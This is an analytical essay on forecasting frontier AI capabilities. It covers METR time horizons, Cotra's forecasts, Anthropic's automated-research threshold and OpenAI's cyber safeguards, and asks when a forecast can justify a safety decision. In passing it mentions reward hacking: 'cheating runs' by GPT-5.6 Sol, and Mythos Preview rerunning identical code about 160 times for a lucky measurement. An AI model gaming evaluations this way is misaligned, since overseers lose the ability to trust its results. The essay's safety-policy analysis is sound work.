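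METR also changed its test between the forecast and the result. When it expanded the task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow, and their estimates fell by up to 20%. If these changes span the possible conversions, 13 hours 25 minutes on the old scale is between 12 and 21 hours on the new one. OpenAI's models are well below that range, Opus 4.6 is at its lower end, and Mythos Preview is inside it. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Mythos Preview would have exceeded the bound if METR had applied it to the whole industry. The 20-hour figure becomes 18 to 31 hours, and Mythos Preview's central estimate is just below that range.

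Even the comparison with 20 hours is shaky, because METR does not trust its suite's measurements above 16 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By February, METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. If a model had exceeded 20 hours, METR could have said only that it was above 16. Forecasters who state a bound therefore need a test that can still measure beyond it when the forecast is checked.

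The projection was also meant to cover OpenAI's internal models, but its result for them is unclear. The table has no direct evidence on those models. The best indirect evidence is METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June. If OpenAI had a comparable model 60 days earlier, as METR assumes, it had one by late April. Sol's horizon was below the bound when METR counted cheating runs as failures, but more than five times the bound when METR discarded them.

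### Was the finding of low risk right?

The bound held, but METR's conclusion about risk could have been right or wrong either way, because it also depended on several steps after the forecast. Some of these steps can be checked too.

METR was too optimistic about reliability, which made its argument more cautious. It expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter of the 50% horizons, but they were less than a fifth for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. METR had also cited its study from early 2025, which found that AI gave experienced developers little or no productivity benefit. That finding soon went out of date. In its February progress report, METR said that newer models did seem to speed developers up materially, but it could not measure the effect well, partly because some developers left out work that they expected AI to accelerate.

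The speed-up was probably still far below tenfold, since METR's autumn estimate for AI development at Anthropic was only about twofold. That estimate covers a different company and a later period, and it is for the overall pace of development, which is a broader measure than the speed of individual researchers.

The assumption that benchmarks overstate practical ability held up less well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, AI agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform. These precisely specified projects would take people weeks or months, and the agents did better on them than their measured time horizons suggested. The assumption may still hold for messy work such as running a shop. But if agents can already complete some tasks many times longer than their measured horizon, the benchmark is not an upper bound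 for every kind of task.

METR published no evaluation report on the question when the six months ended in May. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports, and none published between November 2025 and June 2026 concerns an OpenAI model. The finding of low risk seems to have been right about automated research, since the June report on Sol ruled out full automation. However, the report relied partly on the long-term trend to reach that conclusion.

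### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by December, and her forecast was higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

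A few weeks later, METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast of 24 hours much too conservative. It implied that horizons would double only once more in ten months, when they had been doubling every four to seven months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by December, which would require a doubling about every three months.

Cotra's revision depended heavily on one noisy measurement, that of Opus 4.6. The uncertainty in that measurement was about as large as the uncertainty she had allowed for a year of progress. If the errors are roughly normal in doublings, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 implies a 60% interval of about 1.5 doublings, while her range of 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4.

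Much of the jump also came from the five public research tasks. On private tasks alone, METR put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by no more than 10%, so Opus 4.5 would still be at roughly five hours. On that basis, the horizon grew by about half a doubling in two and a half months, close to the pace Cotra assumed in January.

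Besides the horizon, she relied on results from METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These results are more persuasive than the exact number of hours, and together with the compiler and the game they were a good reason to revise the forecast, though perhaps not to quadruple it.

Later evidence suggests that Cotra's January median will prove far too low and her March guess slightly too high. The Information's report of week-long tasks implies that GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon at its release in September. With the 3.6-month doubling time in the same report, horizons would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The report is second-hand, though, and its tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind.

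There may never be a clear answer, because task length becomes a doubtful measure for tasks this long. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months can be divided up too, though less neatly. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces and pass work to one another, they might make progress on projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task. Even so, a forecast of a horizon of several hundred hours should specify which tasks it covers.

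### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Cotra's January forecast was too low because horizons grew faster than past trends implied, as had happened before. METR's original paper of March 2025 found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the recent pace might be closer to four. METR (2026) reported that horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months. The seven-month trend predicted 2.4-fold growth and the four-month trend 4.8-fold, so both were too low. Metavert gives METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 as about 129 days per doubling, with an interval from 104 to 158 days.

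AISI revised its doubling time for cyber tasks in the same direction, from eight months to about four. If the newer rate is right, a forecast that used the older one for a year would be too low by a factor of almost three. AISI's comparison of token budgets implies even faster growth. Over six months, a forecast based on the eight-month rate would be too low by a factor of about three at the smaller budget and ten at the larger. A forecast can therefore be too low because models improve faster than expected, because testers start giving them more computation, or both.

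These errors are not independent. The spread of reasoning models affected software and cyber tasks at about the same time, and it also upset the benchmark forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues. When two institutions revise their doubling times after the same change in training, a forecaster has little more than one case to learn from.

Forecasts for a single company have sometimes been too high. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every four months, OpenAI's next measured model should have reached about 4 hours by mid-November, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached only 2 hours 42 minutes. METR still called this on trend, because it fell between the predictions of the original paper's four-month and seven-month trends. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the four-month rate would have taken the horizon from 5.9 hours to almost 10 in three months, but the measured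 value fell slightly.

Forecasts for a single developer can miss partly because the frontier is the best result from any company. Anthropic's jump to 12 hours in February raised the frontier while OpenAI's models stayed near six. A forecaster who applies the industry's growth rate to one developer will often be too high for a few months, then too low when that developer makes its own jump. It was therefore sensible for METR to estimate growth from OpenAI's models alone, but its bound is little help in judging what OpenAI's competitors could do.

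The table gives these errors in doublings. METR and Cotra published the forecasts listed under their names. The other trend-based rows are calculations from the published rates.

| Forecast | Period | Error |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, all developers | 9 months | 1.3 too low |
| METR's four-month trend, all developers | 9 months | 0.3 too low |
| AISI's eight-month trend, if four months is right | 12 months | 1.5 too low |
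| Cotra's January median, against a 40-hour horizon in September | 8 months | 0.7 too low |
| Four-month trend, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 months | 0.6 too high |
| Four-month trend, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 3 months | 0.8 too high |

The typical error is about one doubling, which matches the value of σ_f in the earlier examples. This is only a rough check, because there are just six cases, they overlap, and they were chosen after the results were known. The longer-range forecasts were all too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety decision. Cotra's forecast was for the end of the year, so its error will grow if horizons keep rising until December.

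### How few forecasts concern latent capability

All these forecasts are of demonstrated capability, D, because they predict the score a future model will get in a test. To forecast latent capability, L, and check the forecast, someone would have to take an existing model, predict the best result that a specified actor could get from it by a specified date, and then have that actor try. A forecaster can have an excellent record of predicting the next model's score and still not know how much capability each test misses.

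To show whether people have learned to get more from an old model, a retest would need to keep the tasks and scoring rules fixed and change only the elicitation. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% in January 2026, but METR had changed the tasks, so the increase does not show that elicitation had improved.

Two of the studies described earlier come closer. Jones and colleagues forecast how well the best of many prompts would work on existing Claude models, though only for more attempts of the same kind. Pimpale and colleagues in effect forecast an overhang on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecast was much too large. One test of repeated sampling and one comparison of harnesses on a coding benchmark provide very little evidence for estimating the error in G. Neither involved an attacker who learned from failure, fine-tuned the model or waited for better methods.

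METR's projection could supply another case. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the harnesses it tried and the token budget are known. If OpenAI keeps the model available, METR could rerun the original 170 tasks with the best current harness and compare the two horizons. It would learn more if several forecasters wrote down their upper bounds before the rerun.

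## Deciding whether a forecast can carry a safety decision

A forecast is *load-bearing* if a safety decision would be unjustified without it. METR's projection for OpenAI was load-bearing, because no test could cover models that OpenAI had yet to build. Other forecasts matter less, because the developer would take the same precautions whatever the forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws this distinction. If Anthropic already has the safeguards it would need above a threshold, it may spend less effort on determining whether the model has crossed it.

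### What the rules ask for

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to treating the overhang as something to estimate. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who do are expected to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic misusers could get from the model. Their limits on acceptable risk have to include a safety margin for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the accuracy of similar past assessments. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the next level of risk, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

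In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied more on acting early. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests with an alert level below the real threshold, so that a model that tests below the alert level should not cross the threshold before the next round of tests. Choosing that level requires forecasting how much a model could improve between rounds.

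Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, it had to decide which set of safeguards each model required, and it used its tests mainly to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. It still has to judge whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and it now also publishes regular Risk Reports on the overall danger. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the assessment in the latest report. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

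The policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the current wording of the second condition, which applies only if Anthropic does "observe or expect" the doubling. An expected doubling is a forecast, so a forecast alone can meet the threshold.

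All four texts leave open how likely a crossing has to be before the developer must act. Two decisions from 2026 show how differently developers can answer that question.

### The bend in Anthropic's index

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to rule out the AI research threshold, since a model that failed them lacked skills needed to reach it. Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed nearly all of the tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule out the threshold. Anthropic instead looked at the trend in its models' capabilities. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models' scores on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted one straight line to the index scores of its best models up to a chosen break and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

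Growth rose about 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5. It rose about 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4, with the break at Opus 4.6. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on the score difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. Over so short an interval, a two-point error in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and the result changed with the choice of benchmarks.

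Even the lowest ratio was close to a doubling, but the threshold requires AI to have caused the acceleration, and Anthropic concluded that it had not. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they reported little help from the models available at the time. It considered the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details were sensitive. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed.

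Anthropic also argued that the index is backward-looking, since Mythos Preview cannot have caused the gains that went into building it. That is correct, but it also means the index provided no evidence about how much the model would speed up work on its successors.

Anthropic therefore had to estimate the model's effect on future progress, and it started from a staff survey. Respondents reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been with no AI. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress would less than double, and that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times larger. Suppose the relation is

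progress multiplier = upliftᵉ

where e measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. A doubling at an uplift of 40 implies an e of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift then makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the study of password-locked models, estimated that a true fourfold speed-up of staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an e of about 0.40, and a doubling at an uplift of only 5.6. The two estimates of the uplift needed to cross the threshold differ by a factor of seven.

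The survey figure is doubtful too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to have helped as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock. People may be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks they give to the model rather than how much more they get done overall.

The most significant factor in Anthropic's judgement was that its staff used Mythos Preview every day and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view by talking to employees and watching their work. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. Those four were in effect forecasting an elicitation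 gap. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not have that discussion.

Anthropic published several of the model's failures to support the judgement. In one, after Mythos Preview had finished optimising some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had several people working on such problems and did not expect better elicitation to solve them in general. Outside testers found similar weaknesses, but they also found that the model rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Mythos Preview had too little time to finish, so the testers treated its result as a lower bound.

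Daily use is valuable evidence because it does not depend on any benchmark, but it mostly concerns the first way of meeting the threshold, replacing the staff. To cover the second, Anthropic argued that AI was unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme skill in some core area, which people would notice. Relying on that forecast, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

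### From April to November

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, which covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's staff survey was small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

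The trend seemed at first to return to normal. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above it. This was consistent with a one-time jump. However, Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, and it came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help.

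By August, the judgement was much closer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the definition of the threshold, and the company told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

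METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, because the threshold is meant as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

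The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures from METR's longer investigation, which ran from August to October and included unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause and thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That uplift implies a multiplier of 1.6 under Anthropic's estimate of e and 2.7 under Greenblatt's, so the measured 1.9 falls between them. Anthropic's figure may have been somewhat too low, though both estimates depend on staff's self-reports.

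*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports two reasons METR might be overstating the acceleration. It could be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, or Anthropic's earlier progress could have been faster than its scores suggested.

The October findings count against the assumption behind the April judgement. People still directed the research, and AI sped it up mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Progress had roughly doubled even though AI had not replaced senior staff. The April judgement about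 Mythos Preview may still have been right, because the later acceleration came with newer models.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published a system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future research. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not report them because of Anthropic's redactions.

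### The level OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It did not wait for a test to confirm this. Astra's success on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, suggests that the caution was reasonable. Success on a simulated network does not prove that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it makes that possibility much harder to dismiss.

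OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that its model was below the threshold, while Anthropic had in effect put it on the claim that AI was already causing a doubling. If both companies had believed there was a 30% chance of a crossing, OpenAI's approach would have led to stronger safeguards and Anthropic's would not. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage at once, whereas the AI research threshold is meant to provide a warning before the danger arrives. But an early warning is only useful if the developer acts on it early, and waiting for strong evidence uses up the extra time.

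Anthropic handled Mythos Preview's cyber skills differently. It kept the model from general release and offered it to a limited number of partners for defensive work, which its policy did not require. The model had already found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Once a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability, that capability alone is enough to justify the decision, and nobody needs to forecast whether the model has an overhang.

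### How likely is too likely?

A simple decision rule makes the burden of proof explicit. Let p be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, H the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of those safeguards. The developer should add them when

p × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C/H. If the harm avoided is 50 times the cost, the trigger is 1/50, or 2%.

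In the earlier horizon example, a strong test and a weak one both gave a reading of 8 hours, but the chance of exceeding the threshold was 0.1% with the strong test and 12% with the weak one. At 0.1%, the safeguards would prevent an expected harm worth 5% of their cost, so the developer can go without them. At 12%, the expected harm is six times their cost, so the developer should add them. A policy based only on scores would treat the two cases the same and get one of them wrong.

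After the strong test, the probability stays below the 1% trigger even if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the evaluators overlooked weak elicitation. If the harm were 1,000 times the cost, the trigger would be 0.1%, and that same one-in-twenty chance would be enough to change the decision. Few forecasters can defend a probability as low as 0.1%, so for the worst harms the developer will usually have to add the safeguards.

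Developers also have more than two options. Safeguards differ in cost and in how much harm they prevent, so each has its own trigger. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Safeguard | Harm avoided ÷ cost | Trigger | At 0.1% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and checking what the model does | 2,000 | 0.05% | Add | Add |
| Restricting the most dangerous uses | 50 | 2% | Leave out | Add |
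| Pausing development for months | 5 | 20% | Leave out | Leave out |

The rule also limits how much a better test is worth. At a probability of 12%, a developer who acts immediately is certain to pay C, the cost of the safeguards. With a perfect test that settled the matter before any harm occurred, the developer would pay C only 12% of the time, so the test is worth up to 88% of C. When safeguards are cheap, installing them makes more sense than paying for weeks of further testing.

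The rule is harder to apply honestly than to calculate, because the developer bears most of C, in lost sales and slower work, while other people would suffer most of H. A developer who counted only a tenth of the harm would get a ratio of 5 instead of 50, and a trigger of 20%. It would then go without safeguards at a forecast of 12%, even with the correct formula and an accurate forecast. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to set the ratio, or at least see it.

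Under this rule, the argument over Anthropic's factor of 1.97 seems less important. If METR's errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. The threshold has other conditions, so this is not exactly the probability of crossing it, but no plausible correction would bring it near 2%. Anthropic's choice of safeguards should therefore hardly depend on whether the best estimate is slightly above or below two.

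### Upper bounds, doubts and precaution

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, proposes that developers act on a 95% upper bound instead of a central estimate. In the horizon example, the threshold is 32 hours, and the upper bound is about 19 hours after the strong test and 42 hours after the weak one. The developer would therefore act only in the weak case, as it would under the 2% trigger. This method doesn't require an estimate of the harm, which helps when people's estimates differ by factors of ten. Outsiders can also check over time how often results exceed the bounds.

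Acting when a 95% bound exceeds the threshold means acting when p is above 5%, so the proposal implicitly assumes that the harm avoided is 20 times the cost of safeguards. If the harm were 50 times the cost, a developer following the proposal would do nothing at a probability of 3%, even though the decision rule requires safeguards above 2%. The proposal works better if the percentile depends on the severity of the harm, with a 98% bound for a trigger of 2% and a 99.9% bound for a trigger of 0.1%. It also needs to specify that "95% bound" means the 95th percentile, because the top of an ordinary 95% interval is the 97.5th percentile.

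Developers might also be tempted to report a narrow range. Lowering the standard deviation in the weak example from 0.85 to 0.6 brings the 95% bound down to just under 32 hours without changing the central estimate. The decision then depends on a standard deviation that outsiders find hard to check, so the forecaster's record matters a great deal.

Some people doubt that capability forecasts are good enough to guide decisions. Barnett and Thiergart objected that there may be too few generations of models to establish a track record. The past year has given these doubts more support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Anthropic's record was no better. In October, it warned in its listing documents that it might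 not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

These failures are a good reason not to rely on central estimates, but developers still need to forecast. A developer who uses the test score instead of a forecast is assuming an overhang of zero, which is a worse forecast than most of those that failed. The errors were also mostly underestimates, so a forecaster can allow for them by raising the estimate and widening its upper range.

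The doubters are right in many cases, because a forecast is only worth making if it could change the decision. Suppose the threshold for installing a safeguard is a probability of 0.1%, and every informed person puts the probability between 1% and 30%. The developer should install it, and spending a month narrowing that range wouldn't change the decision. Forecasts are most useful for expensive safeguards, where the range of reasonable estimates includes the threshold, and for work that has to begin months in advance.

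A third position is to take precautions without a forecast. Anthropic did roughly this for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it applied its strong real-time filters. This approach avoids a long argument about probabilities, and it works well when a safeguard imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

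Requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability is too demanding as a general rule. If testing can never establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, then a developer can never rule out that a model has crossed any given threshold, and the rule would justify every safeguard for every model. Strong restrictions also harm safety in some ways. Because Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners, other defenders could not use it to find flaws in their own systems. Anyone who takes some precautions but not others must think some dangers are more likely or more serious. They are using probabilities without stating them, and it would be better to write them down.

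### Tests for a load-bearing forecast

The standard of evidence should depend on how the developer uses the forecast. If the forecast leads to more safeguards, as Anthropic's November determination should, the developer loses some money and time if it is wrong. If the forecast is used to justify going without them, as in April, a mistake can expose other people to the danger. A forecast that permits less protection should pass six tests, and a developer whose forecast fails any of them should act as if the model might be over the threshold.

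The forecaster must first state the quantity precisely enough for someone else to check it later. Every forecast needs a probability, and a forecast about misuse also needs to specify the actor, budget, date and level of performance. Anthropic's threshold shows how much can depend on the definition. METR compared recent growth with the average before October 2025, but according to Zinner, the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If progress in that fastest period was 20% faster than the average, a ratio of 1.9 against the average becomes about 1.6 against that period. Anthropic also revised the threshold between its two Risk Reports, so anyone who scores an earlier forecast should use the earlier definition.

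The forecaster also needs a record of scored forecasts, and probably nobody yet has a long enough one for dangerous capabilities. Until someone does, forecasters should base their uncertainty on past forecasting errors, typically about one doubling of the time horizon, rather than on how well a curve fits old data. Secrecy makes a record harder to build, but Anthropic could give its forecasts to METR, which could publish the scores once the results were known and the details had lost most of their value.

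Independent inputs matter because several figures can share one source. The factor of 1.97 came from Anthropic's private report and the factor of 1.9 from its index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In April, the survey, the interviews and the officer's judgement all relied on the impressions of people at Anthropic. METR's access in the autumn was an improvement because outsiders could question staff and analyse the data themselves, but the data were still Anthropic's. For a decision about misuse, an independent source might be a different laboratory's elicitation team or evidence from real attacks.

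Every forecast that supports a safety decision should have an expiry date, because one with a comfortable margin for today's model may cover new models for only about three months. In the horizon example, after the strong test, the estimate was about 11 hours with a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings. The chance of exceeding 32 hours stays below 2% until the estimate reaches about 16 hours. If new models follow a trend that doubles every four months, the estimate will reach 16 hours in a little over two months, and by three months the chance will be nearly 5%. Uncertainty about the growth rate would shorten the time the chance stays below 2%.

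Anthropic's assessments went out of date about as quickly. The August report covered the July models, but METR was examining another model that finished training in September or October. METR's review of the August report came out nearly four months after the date it covered. A review that slow can show whether a developer reasons well, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake about the models in use.

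A trend-break alarm is a limit, set in advance, on how far results may depart from the trend. If results cross it, the developer learns before the forecast expires that it may have failed. Anthropic's index could serve as such an alarm, since Anthropic treats a lack of acceleration as good evidence that AI is not causing any. But an index responds slowly. Suppose growth doubles from 15.5 to 31 points a year and the forecaster can't recognise a departure smaller than 6 points. The alarm then sounds between four and five months after the change, and the research that caused the change happened even earlier. The developer can shorten the delay by including models it has not released. thezvi points out that with public models alone, people could still argue that Mythos Preview had been a single jump.

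The developer must also decide in advance how to respond to a warning. When the index rose above its trend in April, Anthropic interviewed its own researchers and found an explanation. That explanation may well be correct, but people who look for a reason only after seeing a surprising result can usually find one. The safeguards also stayed the same during the investigation. It would be better to name an outside investigator in advance and apply the stronger safeguards until the investigation ends.

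The last test is whether the developer has a fallback if the forecast fails. The plans in Anthropic's policy for the AI research threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, and systematically testing whether its models are trustworthy. After meeting the threshold, the company wrote in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications. It would have been safer to have these measures running already, because a developer that recognises an acceleration only after it has happened will not have time to build them.

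Any fallback meant to limit the damage from a mistaken forecast needs testing too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed that its filters for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap in coverage, which it did not notice at the time. A forecaster who relied on those filters would have been wrong for most of a year. A model whose weights anyone can download has no such fallback, so the decision to publish the weights depends entirely on the forecast, and the trigger should be lower.
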